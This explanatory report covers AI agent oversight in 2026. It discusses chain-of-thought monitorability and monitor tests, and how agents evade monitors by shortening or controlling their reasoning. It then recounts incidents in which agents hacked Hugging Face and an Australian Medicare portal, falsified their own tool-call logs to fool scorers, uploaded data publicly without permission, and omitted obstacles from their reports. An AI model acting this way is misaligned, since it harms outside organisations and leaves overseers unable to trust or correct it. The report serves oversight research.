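Most of these systems rely on a person to read alerts and decide what to do. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, argue that companies depend on such people without giving them the means to do the job. To intervene in time, overseers need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have control over it. Passi and Singh say builders tend to concentrate on intervention because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. The person nominally in charge may then take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

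In one example, a system of five agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, exchanging 90 messages that totalled 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes about half an hour, and understanding why the agents chose each step could take longer. Supervising agents while they work is harder still, because the plan may change before the supervisor has understood it. Passi and Singh add that more reliable agents can be harder to supervise, since people become complacent when they rarely find a fault.

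False alerts make this worse. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts routinely miss critical signals among thousands of daily alerts. A filter reduces the number of alerts, but a person still has to decide whether the bank's agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against an applicant. That decision requires knowledge of both lending and AI.

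One reply is to have AI do most of the monitoring, as the laboratories do, and have people review only the few cases that need judgement. Arora thinks this works only in part, because companies rarely give the monitoring model clear instructions about what to look for. People would also see only what the monitor had flagged, so they could not correct for what it missed.

Another reply is that human review can work very well under the right conditions, and one of Passi and Singh's own cases supports this. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. By chance, the result fell within the permitted margin, so an automatic check would have passed it. The scientists found the error when they reviewed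 how the agent had worked. They had the records, the expertise and the time, and they were testing the agent rather than relying on its answer.

Passi and Singh want people to stay involved in oversight, but they want builders to replace the scrolling log with the few signs that would help someone recognise a problem quickly. In the same laboratory, a researcher used a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, he knew at once that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The graph would miss some errors, such as labels attached to the wrong video frame. A bank could similarly show the credit database's reply beside each decision to open an account.

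Their evidence is stronger for reviewing finished work than for supervising agents live, because the laboratory team examined its runs afterwards. They also focus mainly on ordinary users, who have less time and training than the specialists who read alerts at Anthropic. But their recommendation that deployers give overseers enough authority applies to specialists too. Carlucci and colleagues found that the developers' public documents name someone who can approve a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who can withdraw that approval. At the bank, an officer who recognises a bad account within minutes needs the power to freeze it, because the customer could keep spending the overdraft while the officer waited a day for a manager's approval.

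## Whether an agent's reasoning and actions can be understood

A complete record of an agent's work is useful only if someone can interpret it correctly. If the trace of the bank's account-opening agent includes the sentence "the names match", more detailed logging would not show whether the model compared the names, because the log already contains everything the model wrote.

### Monitorability and where to find evidence

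The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which others can catch an agent doing something undesirable.

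Monitorability depends on the agent, the monitor and the question the monitor has to answer. A fraud specialist might understand a trace that a general-purpose model can't interpret. A trace may also show clearly that an agent skipped a credit check but give no evidence about whether it discriminated. A monitorability score therefore applies only to one combination of agent, monitor, evidence and task.

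AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists four "oversight surfaces", or places where a monitor can find evidence. The table applies them to the bank's agent.

| Surface | Evidence at the bank | How it could become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it reads the passport | The numbers might stop corresponding to concepts that people recognise |
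| Chain of thought | The note that the names match | The model might do its reasoning internally instead of in text |
| External actions | The failed credit query and the new account | The work might become too complex for the monitor to judge |
| Messages between agents | The request to the credit firm's agent | Agents might exchange numbers instead of sentences |

The full report behind that summary, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), divides the subject differently, into model behaviour, chain of thought, internal activations and circuits, memory architectures and honesty training. It draws on published research, the researchers' own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. The researchers identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate, and predicted that its foundations at the time would probably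 erode unless developers acted.

### What written reasoning can reveal

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. It can get past that limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next token. On a hard problem, the chain of thought therefore contains some of the steps on which the answer depends, and a monitor can read them. On an easy problem, the model can work out the answer within its layers and may write very little.

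*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, AISI and other organisations, recommended reading a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. It acknowledged that this would miss some misbehaviour and warned that the method might be fragile. It asked developers to consider how their decisions in building a model would affect the method.

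Experiments have shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out an important influence on its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a study from April 2025 in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

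These results concern faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the factors that influenced the answer. Checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint is a strict test of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

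A monitor may not need a fully faithful account of the agent's reasoning. If the bank's agent wrote "the credit database returned nothing, but I will open the account anyway", the monitor could catch the fault even if the text omitted other influences on the decision. But an explanation could be faithful in most respects and still omit the one fact the monitor needs.

### Testing monitorability directly

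Researchers can test a monitor directly by giving it cases where they already know the truth and counting how often it is right. METR (2026) began publishing work of this kind in January. METR suggests that the results could help determine how much monitoring an agent needs and what makes some agents easier to monitor.

OpenAI has built a set of tests of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
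- Process tests use problems with a few known methods of solution. The monitor has to identify the method the model used.
- Outcome-property tests concern a fact about the result that researchers can establish separately, such as whether the model completed a secret harmful task. The monitor has to detect that fact.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data sets and the code for the scoring measure, called g-mean². This is the square of the geometric mean of two success rates, so it equals their product:

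g-mean² = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases passed

A monitor that flags 80% of the positive cases and passes 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it passes none of the negative cases, and one that flags nothing also scores zero. One that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. The measure does not depend on how common faults are, so a monitor with a high score can still produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare.

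Intervention tests are also hard to interpret because a model may give different answers to the same question by chance. If it changes its answer after receiving a hint, the hint may not have caused the change. Guan and colleagues added a filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by this noise.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's researchers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that monitors did better when they could read an agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions. The leading models of the time were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Weak monitors also did better with more computing time per case, especially when they could read the reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions helped too, because the monitor could read the reasoning behind the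 agent's replies.

Direct tests cover only the faults that researchers thought to include, and their results depend on the monitor used. Researchers therefore also track two abilities that could make agents harder for any monitor to check.

### Two indirect measures

One relevant measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have the model answer without any written working and express the problem's difficulty as the time a person would need. The model itself may take only seconds to solve a problem that takes a good student 40 minutes.

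This ability matters for monitorability because a model that doesn't need to write out intermediate steps for a task may leave no useful reasoning to read. A model might write less without any deception, simply because it can do more within its layers.

But the measure shows what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the model may still write out much of it in ordinary use. Mathematics problems also differ from most agents' work. The bank's agent, for example, cannot work out an applicant's credit score internally, however capable it is. It has to query the database, and the trace records the query.

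The other measure, chain-of-thought controllability, is how far a model can shape its reasoning on request. Researchers might ask a model to solve a problem without mentioning a particular topic in its reasoning, then check whether it complied. A model that can do this could also leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

A model that can omit something from its text when instructed will not necessarily do so in deployment. The instruction tells the model what to omit, whereas a deployed agent would need a reason to hide something and some idea of what would reveal it. Avoiding one word might also leave plenty of other evidence. A model with little control over its text could still be hard to monitor if it wrote very little, such as only "done".

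OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, calls both measures imperfect proxies but still concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

### How the measures changed during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. It found their reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor, but warned that this might change if agents learned to reshape or obscure it when they knew they were being monitored.

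By September, controllability had risen to 60.9% for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast's report on tests OpenAI published with the new model. The comparison used reasoning of matched lengths. Otherwise, a model could improve its score just by writing less, since a shorter text offers fewer chances to break an instruction.

OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, reports that Astra often produces shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and that its reasoning is empty or nearly empty more often. OpenAI linked this change to Astra's greater ability to complete tasks without first putting them into words. However, OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra uses steganography, which means hiding reasoning inside seemingly unrelated text. Without steganography, a model could hide only work that is simple enough to do without written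 steps.

AISI published its own results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures here come from a Chinese press account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI tested models on mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. Without written working, no earlier model AISI had tested could solve problems above about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems of about 40 minutes.

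The increase is nearly sevenfold, but the exact figure is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis, estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, within a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. AISI's figure is at the top of the likelier range. Astra did equally well on all the questions in some tests, so those tests could not show where it begins to fail. Leaving them out lowered the estimate to 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low, according to the analysis.

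AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Even a small error rate would explain this. If a model has a 5% chance of a slip in every thousand words, and the slips are independent, it has only a 21% chance of getting through 30,000 words without one (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Long tasks may therefore remain easier to monitor, as long as models still need to reason in writing to complete them.

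These tests gave models explicit instructions, and AISI had no figures on how often models omit evidence unprompted in real use. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. However, AISI found recent models better at this than earlier ones.

Monitorability has declined in more than one company's models. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Taylor and colleagues concluded in December that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected in May.

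### Possible causes

OpenAI's November study examined how several stages of building a model affect the two indirect measures. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training were better at reasoning without text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For example, a model that consistently gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. So the general improvement developers aim for also seems to reduce the need for written reasoning.

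Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, could increase its control over its reasoning, as could training on text generated by other models. This may be because a model rewarded for following instructions in its answers also learns to follow them in its reasoning.

In September, OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the shift in Astra. That is hard to reconcile with its November study, which Инк reports covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and attributed the loss of transparency partly to architecture. Both could be true if Astra's architecture did not include the changes that matter, but since the study included Astra, OpenAI may have revised its view.

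Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of computing steps a model can perform without the computation passing through something people can read. An ordinary language model must write a token after each pass through its layers, which keeps the depth low. A model that fed its internal numbers back into itself could compute for much longer without writing anything. Redwood suggests that outside evaluators could verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the models' architecture.

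Cost also gives deployers a reason to choose models that are harder to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model with longer reasoning could match the ability of a larger model with shorter reasoning and was easier to monitor, but used more computing overall. A deployer handling millions of requests would pay for the extra computing on every one, but would benefit only on the few where something went wrong.

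### When reasoning makes a monitor worse

AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. This result seems to contradict OpenAI's earlier tests.

OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records in the comparison or explain the decline. If both versions used the same number, these percentages could have come from as few as 37 records each, with seven violations missed in one version and 19 in the other. Even with so few records, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap if the records were independent. But if they came from a few scenarios that AISI ran repeatedly, the result might depend on some peculiarity of those scenarios.

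More evidence should not make an ideal reader less accurate, since it could ignore anything useless. The monitor must therefore have given the reasoning the wrong weight or become worse at using the evidence from the actions. For example, it may have trusted an innocent explanation too much.

Suppose a monitor judges from an agent's actions that a violation is 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and raises an alert above 50%. It then finds an innocent explanation in the reasoning. In older agents, such explanations appeared in 90% of sound runs and 30% of bad ones, so the new odds are

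1.5 × (0.30 ÷ 0.90) = 0.5

or a probability of about 33%, and the monitor cancels the alert. But suppose a newer agent writes equally innocent explanations in 85% of its bad runs. The odds should then be

1.5 × (0.85 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.4

or a probability of about 59%, and the alert should stand. A monitor that gives explanations the same weight as before would wrongly cancel it. Reading the reasoning would therefore help with the older agent and do harm with the newer one.

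People can make the same mistake, as the code reviewers did when they read an agent's explanation before judging its work. A bank officer who reads a convincing reason for skipping a credit check could overlook the empty reply in the trace.

The choice of monitor may also have contributed. AISI warns that models from the same family can have similar blind spots, so GPT-6.2 Astra might accept explanations like those it would write itself. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also prevented AISI from testing another company's model on the same reasoning.

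Length may also be a factor, since a few suspicious commands are easier to overlook among thousands of words of ordinary reasoning than in a short list of actions. However, OpenAI's earlier research found that longer reasoning usually helped monitors. If length made monitoring harder here, perhaps Astra's extra text contained less relevant evidence.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could give the same records to monitors from several companies, replace Astra's reasoning with a neutral summary of equal length, or remove only the sentences that justify its actions. If seeing the reasoning made another company's monitor more accurate but OpenAI's less accurate, the more likely cause would be similarity between the models. If it made both less accurate, the cause would more likely be the text of the reasoning.

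Before this question is settled, deployers could have the monitor judge the agent's actions first, then use its reasoning only to add alerts, never to cancel them. In AISI's simulation, this rule would have kept missed violations at 19% or lower, but it would also have kept every false alarm from the actions and added any from the reasoning.

### Better behaviour and weaker evidence

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. OpenAI found in its alignment tests that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also says its concerns about monitoring Astra come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

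Some outside evidence supports the claim of better behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan tested whether models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%, so easy tests alone don't explain Astra's low rate.

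Better behaviour can make up for a weaker monitor if the monitor hasn't weakened too much. Suppose an older agent commits 20 violations in 10,000 runs and the monitor misses 10% of them, leaving two undetected. If a newer agent commits only ten in as many runs but the monitor misses 40%, four go undetected. The newer agent would leave fewer undetected violations than the older one only if the monitor missed less than 20%.

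It is also unclear how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in real use. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down.

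A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being tested, although none of these figures shows that models do this. OpenAI has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is reading it. Telling an agent about its monitor might therefore both discourage bad behaviour and reduce the evidence of it.

The next model did not reverse the trend. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A bank officer who reads only such a report might not learn that the credit database had failed.

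AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile. In May it judged that existing methods largely worked well on current systems. Jordan Taylor, who led the research, said then that, in his personal view, people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad, either from their reasoning or because the models admitted it. The December findings weaken the case for relying on reasoning, but AISI expects monitors to help where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

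### Whether watching actions is enough

If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what agents do. The experts in AISI's May study disagreed about whether this would be enough to prevent harm.

One argument for monitoring actions is that an agent can cause most kinds of harm only by acting. The bank can stop the account from opening without knowing why its agent ignored an empty credit reply. A deployer can block a suspicious action, undo it afterwards, or ask the model for another proposal to use instead, and none of these safeguards requires the model to explain itself honestly.

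The argument against monitoring actions alone is that the same action can be right or wrong depending on why the agent took it. A bank's agent might refuse an overdraft because the applicant's income is too low or because her address suggests her ethnicity, and the tool call would be identical. If monitors cannot read the reason, the bank has to look for a pattern across many refusals, and by then the agent has already treated many people unfairly. In OpenAI's earlier tests, monitors also did far worse with actions and outputs alone than with the reasoning.

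The standard for judging actions can also deteriorate. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes how code written by agents gradually fills a company's systems, where later agents follow it as an example and reviewers treat it as normal. If the agents consistently miss a certain kind of error, the tests they write will tend to miss it too. A monitor could then see every change to the code and still have no reliable standard for recognising the faulty ones.

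Where an independent check is available, the bank does not have to rely on the agent's explanation or the monitor's interpretation. For example, a simple program could compare the name on the form with the name on the passport and record the result. Such a program could not decide whether a customer's explanation for an unusual payment was believable, and banks are more likely to want an agent for judgements like that.

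## How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their agents had gone beyond their remit, according to The Indian Express. The dates in these cases show how long it took the developers, the organisations whose systems the agents entered, and the public to find out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data sets. The agents that attacked it in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Agents with tasks that seemed impossible looked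 for ways to cheat, and some concluded that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and obtained login details for other services. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package store. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

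The agents carried on until the store crashed on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders took the store offline and cancelled the agents' logins. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, that was two days after Hugging Face detected the attack, so it probably noticed on the day the agents got in. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected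 OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face only indirectly, on 20 July. The day before, agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of its part in the attack much later, or from Hugging Face.

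OpenAI's delay was nine days counting from the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems, or 55 days counting from 26 May, when agents first wrote a file to an outside website. But the alert on 27 June came within a day of the agents gaining administrator rights. Staff saw the activity and understood part of it but let it continue, so a faster alert would not have helped.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is easier in hindsight, when engineers know what behaviour to look for. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than a better monitor would.

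Hugging Face's problem, by contrast, was that it could not tell whose agents these were. An OpenAI hostname (the name of one of its computers) appeared in Hugging Face's records, but it was useful only once the two companies exchanged information. A standard agent identifier might have helped Hugging Face identify the operator sooner. It might also have failed, because the agents left the sandbox by a route OpenAI did not know about and sent many requests through other companies' services. Those requests would not have carried an identifier that OpenAI added at the intended exit.

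### Piecing the attack together

Three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which let them examine its records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

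Wijk and colleagues had far more material than they could read, including about 1.2 million message board entries and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the researchers checked samples of their work. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The researchers think a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

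The analysis agents were often unreliable. They made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

The researchers' conclusions also changed as they saw more, and they significantly revised their report after each return visit. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits and 1,196 for the third, including some the researchers already had.

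Most transcripts in this larger record lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions, which the researchers had to reconstruct. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts could be right if the monitors use a different log from the one in the transcripts.

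The Indian Express reported that roughly one in five of the agents had tried to tamper with their activity records. Wijk and colleagues claim only that at least 20% expressed clear interest in doing so. Where agents gave a reason, it was always to trick the automatic scorer, never people.

Hugging Face's own record was much smaller, at about 17,600 actions, but its staff had trouble analysing it too. The Record reports that they tried to use leading AI models, but the models' safety filters, which are designed to stop attackers, blocked the work because it involved attack material. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

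### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training an experimental model to find and interpret public statistics. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

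Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

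Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). He said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In Australian dates, the 97 days between the breach and the announcement divide as follows:

54 days until OpenAI's record of 12 August + 29 days until the email + 14 days until the announcement = 97 days

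OpenAI may have known about the breach somewhat before 12 August, which would make the first period shorter and the second longer. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened only the first period. During the other 43 days, the company had already found the breach, and people were deciding whom to tell and checking what they had heard.

The email was also incomplete. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September to apologise for its handling of the matter, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Someone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have had less reason to replace the credentials.

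In this case, no alert went off on either side. Arora told The Indian Express that the system should have treated an agent that was "denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag. That description fits this agent well, but agents doing research constantly meet broken links and login pages, and they usually have good reasons to look elsewhere. If every second attempt raised an alert, most of the alerts would be false, so a workable rule would have to distinguish between trying another public page and getting around a restriction.

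### Searching the old records

The review that uncovered the Medicare breach has since grown. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and expects the review to take months.

Keeping records is much cheaper than searching them. At the storage price assumed earlier, two cents per gigabyte per month, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching would cost about $1 million a month to keep. The search reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million a month. OpenAI's actual storage costs may well differ, but they would have to be about 15 times higher than this estimate to match the cost of the search.

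With this much data, some incidents surface very late. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed non-public historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. OpenAI found this on 29 September, at least 91 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The Guardian attributed the gap between this disclosure and the Medicare one to the volume of data. The access had been recorded, but nobody had reviewed that part of the record. OpenAI then informed the state after a 48-hour review, much faster than the four weeks it took to notify Services Australia.

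The total of 100 organisations notified is a poor measure of how many break-ins occurred, because the events varied widely in seriousness. OpenAI's list of affected Australian bodies includes the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agents tried and failed to get past access controls and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible.

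In September, OpenAI also began to publish cases of misaligned behaviour by its agents, and Bühler and colleagues describe two of them. In one, an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website without permission to get a web address to cite. In the other, agents building a spreadsheet together had instructions to use only local files, but a fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing site. Company data ended up on a public site in both cases without a break-in, so a monitor that looked only for signs of hacking could miss both.

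### Other cases and a comparison of dates

Anthropic's agents entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this on 30 July and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. Anthropic's monitors checked only about one in 500 requests in the traffic where its cybersecurity incidents occurred, so the most likely failure is that the monitors raised no alert.

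*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model also got out of a test environment and into real systems. The test took place in May, and Google confirmed the breach in September. The public therefore learned of the breach four months after the test, but Google may have known about it well before then.

In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. The exposure was short compared with the other cases, but someone could have copied the data within minutes.

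The table compares the four cases with the fullest dates.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | New South Wales bushfire data | Anthropic's three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 11–13 July | 18 June | June, day unknown | From April, days unknown |
| Developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 29 September | By 30 July |
| Affected party knew | About 11 July; whose agents, 20 July | 11 September, from an email of 10 September | By 2 October | Unknown |
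| Public knew | 16 July; whose agents, 21 July | 23 September | 2 October | 30 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Record | Transcripts with gaps, the message board and the victim's log | OpenAI's records of past runs | OpenAI's records of past runs | Transcripts |
| Main failure | An alert that staff let pass; no identifier | No alert, then a slow and misdirected notice | A record too large to read | Probably no alert |

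Hugging Face is the only organisation in the table known to have noticed the agents before their developer did. The attack on it was also by far the most disruptive. An agent that only reads a few files gives its victim much less to notice, which may be why the Australian agencies depended on OpenAI to tell them.

### Known incidents and hidden ones

Known incidents can make delays in discovery look shorter than they are, because the delay of an undiscovered incident can't be measured yet. Suppose half of all incidents are discovered after a week and the other half after a year. Three months after a batch of incidents, every known case would have a delay of seven days, while the true average would be 186 days. The cases from 2026 may well understate typical delays for this reason, particularly as OpenAI's review was still running in October.

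The long delays also depend heavily on when OpenAI decided to search its earlier records, which it did because of the Hugging Face attack. If that attack had happened in October instead of July, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach months later, even with the same monitors and records. The delays of 54 and 91 days are therefore a poor measure of how quickly a search finds something once it begins.

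The cases also don't show which company's agents misbehave most. OpenAI has the longest list of incidents, but it has also described an unusually large search. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The value of that finding depends on which transcripts the company had kept and how reliably its search would have detected a breach.

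Most of these incidents arose in training or tests, which could make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards, many impossible tasks and, in some cases, enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. This is substantial evidence that deployed agents are safer, although it comes from OpenAI's own experiments. But the agents did harm Hugging Face, and safer products alone are unlikely to prevent similar incidents in a developer's tests.

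In all four cases in the table, a developer was running the agents itself, so the cases are not direct evidence of how long an incident would go unnoticed at a bank or hospital that runs agents on someone else's model. These organisations use agents with more safeguards, but few could afford to spend $500,000 a day searching their records, and they are less expert at recognising what an agent has done.

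Companies could measure their delays more reliably by staging incidents. Besides testing its monitor on synthetic attacks, a developer could have an agent take an unauthorised but harmless action at a random time, on a system whose owner had agreed to it. The developer could then time how long the monitor took to raise an alert, how long staff took to stop the agent, and how long it took for a usable warning to reach the owner. Because the developer would know about every staged incident, its measurements would include the ones nobody noticed.

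## What people outside the developer can see

Services Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal from an OpenAI email. Outsiders usually see only what an agent does on their own systems, and they depend on the developer or the deployer for information about the rest.

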